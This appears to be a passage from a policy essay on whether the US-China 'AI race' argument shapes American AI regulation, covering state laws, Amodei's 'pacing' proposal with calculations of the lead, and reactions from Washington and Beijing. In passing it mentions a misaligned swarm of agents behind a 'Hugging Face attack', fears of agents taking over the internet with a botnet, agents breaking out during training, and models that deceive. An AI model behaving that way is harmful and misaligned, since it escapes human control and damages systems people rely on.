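In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's budget bill. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. They also argued that companies can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. Thierer made both arguments in his testimony to a hearing on *AI at a Crossroads*, saying that a patchwork of state laws would raise costs for small developers and that America needs a national framework to compete in what some call an "AI Cold War".

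The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws. Senators cared more about protecting specific laws their own states had passed than about the race with China. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, for example, wanted to protect a state law that stops people from using AI to copy musicians' voices.

Supporters tried again that autumn and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, and just over a week later Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. California had passed a similar law, SB 53, in September, and Illinois has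 since passed a frontier AI law.

The race argument may have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act milder. SB 53 drops SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and mostly requires them to publish their safety policies, follow them and report incidents. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act before she signed it. But companies had many objections to both bills, so it is hard to tell how much of the weakening was due to the argument about China.

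Some conservatives share the goal of beating China in AI but have attacked federal efforts to block state AI laws. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that America will lose if nobody uses its technology, and that people won't use AI they don't trust. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* finds that existing state laws are not the chaotic patchwork the administration describes. If the state laws mostly agree, complying with them costs companies less, which weakens the case for blocking them in order to beat China.

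### The Pentagon's strategy

The argument is more convincing for weapons, since armed forces have to fight rivals who may have better ones. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon that reportedly treated moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. If the strategy meant alignment in the technical sense, that ranking makes little sense as a general rule, because a system that chooses targets badly kills people, whereas clerks can correct the mistakes of one that fills in supply forms.

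*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) had already criticised this way of thinking. Engineers who build dangerous systems normally begin with a risk threshold, a level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop this approach for nuclear power, which he suggested should never expose a person to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that he did this during a real nuclear arms race. They think the supposed AI race has become an excuse for dropping such thresholds, and that this will produce unreliable systems that an enemy can exploit.

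The United States was both careful and reckless during the Cold War, so the history is less flattering than they suggest. Starr's limits were for civilian power stations, and the country tested nuclear bombs in the open air until 1963, spreading fallout over its own citizens. Their practical point still holds, because a weapon that fails in battle doesn't help anyone win. Setting a threshold in advance would also let the Pentagon move quickly with systems that meet it.

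### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a professor at Peking University's law school in Shenzhen, examines the argument that all these policies share. The argument, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," is that governments should give up safety rules because speed matters more to national security. In its pure form, the argument is that every extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. He thinks this could make sense only if deregulation created a lasting lead, rules seriously slowed innovation, and racing without safeguards made the country safer overall. He argues that all three assumptions are false.

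Few politicians defend the race argument in its pure form. At the 2025 Paris summit, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive" regulation, which hardly anyone favours, could kill a transformative industry. A fairer version of the argument is that safety rules slow development more than their benefits justify.

Abiri cites figures showing that the American lead over Chinese models in performance fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Epoch's estimate of a seven-month lead is a better guide, but it also gives advocates of deregulation little support, because there is no clear sign that the lead has grown since Trump revoked Biden's order. But this is a weak test, because the lead might have shrunk under stricter rules.

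A short lead can also support either side of the race argument. Abiri takes it to mean that speed brings no lasting advantage, but a three-month delay is a greater threat to a country that is seven months ahead than to one that is five years ahead. Which point matters more depends on whether anything decisive is likely to happen during those seven months.

Some rules slow a developer much more than others. Suppose a law requires three extra weeks of testing before each release, and the developer can start on its next model in the meantime. Every model then comes out three weeks late, but the delays don't accumulate, so a seven-month lead falls to a little over six months and stays there. A law that slowed research itself by 10% would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in about six years if nothing else changed. A law like SB 53 slows developers much less than either,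 because leading companies were already publishing safety policies.

Abiri's evidence that regulation can help innovation comes largely from environmental rules. Reviews of that research generally find that such rules have small effects on competitiveness. This is reassuring, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that emission standards "created Tesla and BYD". BYD, a Chinese carmaker, also received generous subsidies for years. China's AI industry is the more relevant case. According to the Carnegie analysis, China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for the past four years. Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the frontier, with far fewer chips.

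China's rules mostly cover politically unacceptable content and registration with the authorities, so they are an imperfect guide to the cost of testing models for bioweapons risks. Opponents of regulation point instead to Europe, which has strict rules and no company at the frontier. But Europe also has less investment in AI, more expensive electricity and a smaller supply of chips, and it was behind before its AI law existed. Neither example settles whether regulation holds a country back, but China's at least shows that a country can regulate heavily and remain competitive.

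Washington's comparisons with China are inconsistent, since people have argued against regulating AI both because China might not regulate it and because China already does. Sacks criticised Biden's order for burdening American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. At a Senate hearing, the head of an American AI company warned lawmakers against copying the rules that China had adopted. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists his remark under "AI nationalism".

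Abiri's third objection is the strongest. Requiring developers to protect their models from theft is regulation that directly helps preserve a lead. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences protects Americans whoever wins the race. His weak point is that American rules don't bind Chinese developers, so a terrorist refused by an American model may eventually find an openly released Chinese one. But if American models usually reach dangerous abilities first, American safeguards still give hospitals and laboratories several months to prepare.

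The objection that "China will win" if a safety rule is adopted is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how many weeks the rule would delay development. Some safety rules may still not be worth having.

### What studies of framing have found

CSET, which supplied some of the officials behind the chip controls, has also measured how common the race story is in the news. Its study *Contending Frames* drew on 7.9 million articles that 325 news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and searched those about AI for four ways of describing it: as a competition, as killer robots, as a gold rush and as the end of work. Competition was the most common, but it included races between companies as well as countries, so the result doesn't show that journalists were mostly writing about China. The study also didn't measure whether readers believed what they read.

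In a 2018 survey experiment with 2,000 American adults, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI showed some of them short messages about an AI arms race with China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that most of the messages had little effect. The exception, a warning that an arms race could end in war, led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The message that urged Americans to stay ahead of China had no clear effect, perhaps because many people already agreed with it.

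Officials may respond differently from the public. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) tested how American state legislators reacted to different material about AI, and found that stories were as persuasive as expert information. This fits the suspicion that a vivid story about a race can persuade officials as well as a careful briefing can. But the study didn't isolate the effect of a story about China.

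No sizeable experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the race argument on officials or the public. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal trial with 42 volunteers, too few to tell much. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a proper experiment in which people in seven countries chose between packages of AI rules. On average, people in every country preferred safety to innovation, but the experiment did not test whether they would still do so if told that a rival might get ahead.

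Ordinary polls suggest that Americans like the idea of leading in AI but won't give up much for it. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of adults, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, thought it important for their country to be the world leader in AI. Those who named a leader said by three to one that China was more advanced than the United States, the opposite of what tests of the models show. So they already believe that America is behind, yet the public isn't very alarmed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. They may be less willing to accept that after a frightening Chinese breakthrough.

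### Cause or decoration

The Senate's 99 votes suggest that invoking China does not always work in Washington, as do SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which became law while the White House was warning that such laws would lose the race. Samm Sacks, a New America researcher, sees the argument as more powerful. She told Transformer that Washington has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

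The race argument seems to have had the most influence when a president could act alone and few voters would notice the result, as with Biden's chip controls and Trump's shortened testing period. It seems to have had the least influence when legislators had something of their own to protect. For deregulation in general, it seems to have served mostly as added justification, because Trump and the companies wanted deregulation before DeepSeek became famous. These conclusions rest on only a handful of cases, and the officials' private reasons are unknown in all of them.

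The race argument may also gradually change which arguments people make. Heritage defends state laws as a way to beat China. Abiri, who thinks the race is a trap, still judges deregulation by its effect on national security. Even when a rule has nothing to do with China, such as one that protects teenagers from a manipulative chatbot, its supporters now have to explain why it won't help China.

The race argument makes it harder to recommend cooperation. In 2026 Senator Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international rules on AI, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* claims that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez gave Beijing "unwitting assistance" by proposing a moratorium on new data centres. The worry has some basis, since foreign governments do try to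 influence American debates, but the merits of a moratorium don't depend on whether Beijing likes it.

Advocates of caution in China may face the same problem in reverse. The Chinese participant who spoke to Sacks said the Action Plan had made life harder for supporters of guardrails, presumably because their colleagues could now quote an American promise of global dominance. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, and Chinese regulators have continued to warn about loss of control since then. But if the remark is typical, each government's talk of winning weakens the people in the other country who most want to slow down.

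## Whether a lead can be used to slow down

Some of the people who most want to stay ahead of China also want to go slower. They think the United States can do both by building a lead and then using the time it gains for safety work. In 2024, Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of about two years to use this way. By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was proposing a detailed version of this idea, which he called pacing. He meant deliberately slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

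### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 signatures, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

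The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026), but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Even someone who doubts that slowing will ever be necessary could support having the option, so the long list of names is weak evidence that the companies would use it. But it may take years to develop reliable ways of checking what a distant data centre is training, and a government that waits for an emergency before developing them won't have them when it needs them.

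Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports this kind of preparation even though it finds the danger uncertain. It finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up AI or how harmful it would be. It also warns that if governments don't prepare, a public backlash could lead to badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centres.

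The signatories acknowledged that no single company could risk slowing down alone, Axios reported. Six weeks later, Amodei explained how he thought companies could slow down together.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

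He proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
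3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. If slowing down provided "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, he believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much a year of research would reduce the risk, and he doesn't offer a way to estimate it.

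Amodei writes that the second step, pacing in democracies, will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", a passage that Qian quotes. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. Amodei thinks those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If those risks didn't end in disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. So he wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling, model theft and unauthorised distillation.

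In his November follow-up, Amodei outlined a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still opposed a complete pause.

### Spending a nine-month lead

An American lead of nine months can illustrate how much time Amodei's condition allows. That figure is a reasonable guess. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch's average of seven months and adds two for models that American companies haven't released.

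Suppose a rival is nine months behind and keeps advancing at the leader's original speed. If the leader stops, the rival catches up in nine months. If the leader halves its speed instead, the gap closes half as fast, so the rival takes 18 months to catch up.

A leader that is nine months ahead can pause for nine months or work at half speed for 18. Either way, it ends up nine months behind its old schedule, but working at half speed gives safety researchers newer models to study along the way. If it wants to keep a three-month margin, it can fall only six months behind schedule, whether it pauses or slows down.

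Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months. By his own figures, the United States could get one year, the low end of his "extra year or two", only if its lead is the full 12 months and it uses all of it. Any further time would have to come from a slower China or a bigger lead.

But the rival may also slow down when the leader stops. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. The developers train on American models' answers, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data months later for much less. They have less to copy as they catch up.

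Suppose that copying provides half of the rival's speed when it is nine months behind, and that this help shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader's normal speed is 1 and the gap is *g* months, the rival's speed is

0.5 + 0.5 × (*g* ÷ 9).

If the leader stops completely, the rival now takes 18 × ln 2, or about 12.5, months to draw level. If the leader halves its speed, the rival keeps getting closer but never passes it, because the rival on its own can manage only that same speed.

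| What the leader does | Rival doesn't need to copy | Copying provides half the rival's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | Level after 9 months | Level after about 12.5 months |
| Halves its speed | Level after 18 months | Never quite level |

Copying seems to matter a great deal. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation erases about half of that lead. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States could slow down more than many people think without losing its lead. But it doesn't show that copying provides half of China's speed, so the one-half in the example is still a guess.

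The same estimate suggests that American companies could slow down a little without losing much of their lead. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount, each is worth about three months. Halving the computing power they use to develop better models would then mean a one-time loss of about three months of their lead. But it would also give them only about three more months for safety work.

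Another option is to keep developing models at full speed but test each one for an extra six months before release. Chinese developers would then get new American models to learn from six months later, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk points out that this isn't really pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. The extra testing would protect customers from a badly tested product but do nothing about agents that break out during training.

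These calculations treat a month of progress as a fixed amount. A rival that develops AI capable of doing most of its research might cover the leader's last nine months of progress in three. The leader also has to know how big its lead is. If it uses up eight months of what it believes is a nine-month lead, it will be overtaken if the lead is actually six months.

### Getting a bigger lead

Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks their policies imply that a larger lead is always better. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

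Anthropic at least gives a figure, suggesting in its paper on 2028 that action against distillation and evasion of export controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same range as Amodei's "extra year or two". But the company presents this lead as an advantage over China and doesn't commit to slowing down once it exists. A promise to slow down once the lead reaches a stated size, by a measure chosen in advance, would be a much better answer to Qian.

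A leader could also speed up first to build a bigger lead, but this gives it no extra time. Suppose a dangerous level of AI is two years away at normal speed. A leader that has a nine-month lead and pauses for all nine months reaches that level after 33 months. If it first works 50% faster for a year, its lead grows to 15 months, but the dangerous level is then only six months away at normal speed. If it then pauses for 15 months, it still reaches that level 33 months after the start.

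The sprint lets researchers spend the pause studying more advanced models, which could be useful. But if the leader decides not to pause after all, the dangerous AI arrives six months earlier than it would have at normal speed. Lawfare adds that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, in which case the leader would gain less than six months.

Slowing the rival, by contrast, gives the leader an extra month to slow down for every month the rival loses. This is a good reason for Amodei to focus on chips and theft, but slowing China is difficult. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and that many components in American data centres come from China. Chinese companies could also rent the best American chips in Southeast Asia,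 a loophole that Washington moved to close in November.

A very large lead might also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that China could respond by attacking Taiwan or American AI projects while it still had the chance. Bauschard also asks what the lead would be in, since the United States could have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories and vehicles. Security depends on whether one side can do something the other can't counter, and a lead counted in months doesn't measure that.

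### How Beijing heard it

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. President Trump had rejected the proposal the day after it appeared.

*Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, described the plan as choking off China first to widen the gap, then offering conditional talks about slowing down. The commentary is propaganda, but its description of the plan's China policy is fair. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Access to chips is probably what China wants most from the United States in AI, and under this policy American negotiators could not offer it. The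 Soviet Union had a similar reason to distrust the Baruch Plan.

Anthropic thinks a bigger American lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. A country that is far behind in a race has more reason to accept limits on it, but also more reason to suspect that the limits are meant to keep it behind.

Some Chinese commentators seem likely to object to any American position on slowing down. Experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) argued that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse are both trying to contain China. China Daily was less dismissive. It compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, but also called for cooperation wherever "neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

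Chinese distrust doesn't prevent the first two steps, which need only American and allied companies and their governments. It mostly threatens the third, and without that step the extra time can't last much longer than the American lead.

### Objections at home

Trump dismissed calls to slow down and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, which Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei hadn't asked for.

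Trump and Amodei agree that China must not catch up. But Trump wants to keep the whole lead, while Amodei wants to keep enough of it to be safe and use the rest to slow down. Trump's position makes sense if China is the main danger, but much less sense if American AI might get out of control, because a lead over China does nothing to prevent that.

Mark Zuckerberg also doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. But he has called on all laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers instead of making AI improve itself, according to a post by Alexandr Wang reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). This would slow frontier development. It would also suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve.

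Others object to Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition encourages the worst outcomes, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. This is a strong objection to letting the companies set the pace among themselves, but a weaker one to the law Amodei outlined in November, because legislators could set limits he doesn't like.

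Some critics think pacing is far too timid. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei merely asserts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If nobody can yet control superintelligence, a company that builds it a year later with good procedures may still cause a catastrophe.

### An emergency without a race

People who hold that view often use the language of emergency as freely as those who want to race. They also describe a threat to survival and call for measures that would normally be unthinkable, but they see the technology itself as the threat, whoever builds it. Senator Sanders is one example. Another is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an air strike.

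Most proposals are less drastic. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures and described the signatories as a bipartisan coalition. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

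The usual objection to a permanent halt is that China would carry on. A lead only allows a temporary halt, so a lasting ban would need China's agreement and inspections to verify it. But supporters of a ban can reply that even a unilateral halt could delay superintelligence, and this reply is stronger than people usually recognize. In the example where half the rival's speed comes from copying the leader, suppose the leader stops for good when superintelligence is two years away. The rival takes about a year to draw level, then four more years to cover the remaining distance at half speed. Superintelligence arrives after about five years instead of two.

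People could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about the ban. Those who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, would gladly accept three extra years, while those who think people can control it, and that a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship, would see the same halt as surrender.

The government could also treat AI safety research as the emergency. In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety", in which the leading laboratories would work together under government direction. Such a programme wouldn't use up any of the American lead, and it could share some of its results with China with little disadvantage to the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute started an international fund for alignment research in 2025 with about £15 million, a tiny fraction of what the United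 States is spending on the Genesis Mission.

More research funding is probably the easiest of these proposals to defend, because it is useful whether AGI is two years away or twenty. But it doesn't replace slowing down, since extra spending couldn't make up for lost time in Gan's model.

### Alexandr Wang's essay

In January 2025 Wang told Trump in a full-page advertisement that America had to win the AI war. On 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay mainly about whether people would stay in control. He wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling AI that improved itself without limits, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

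Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced that he had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Wang took this as a sign that AI no longer lacked intelligence, only practical knowledge and experiments. He thought AI research was much less demanding than the proof, so he expected models to automate it next.

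Wang also criticised what he called "lazy thinking" in his own industry, the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem is building it safely. A day later he added that "this path is not inevitable". He now rejects part of what people who argue for racing usually assume, which is that somebody will build superintelligence soon and the only choice is who does.

This is more a change of emphasis than a change of mind. "Superintelligence Strategy", which he co-wrote in March 2025, already warned about losing control of AI. He has also gone from selling AI to the Pentagon to running a laboratory that is trying to build superintelligence. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he doesn't say whether Meta is on that path.
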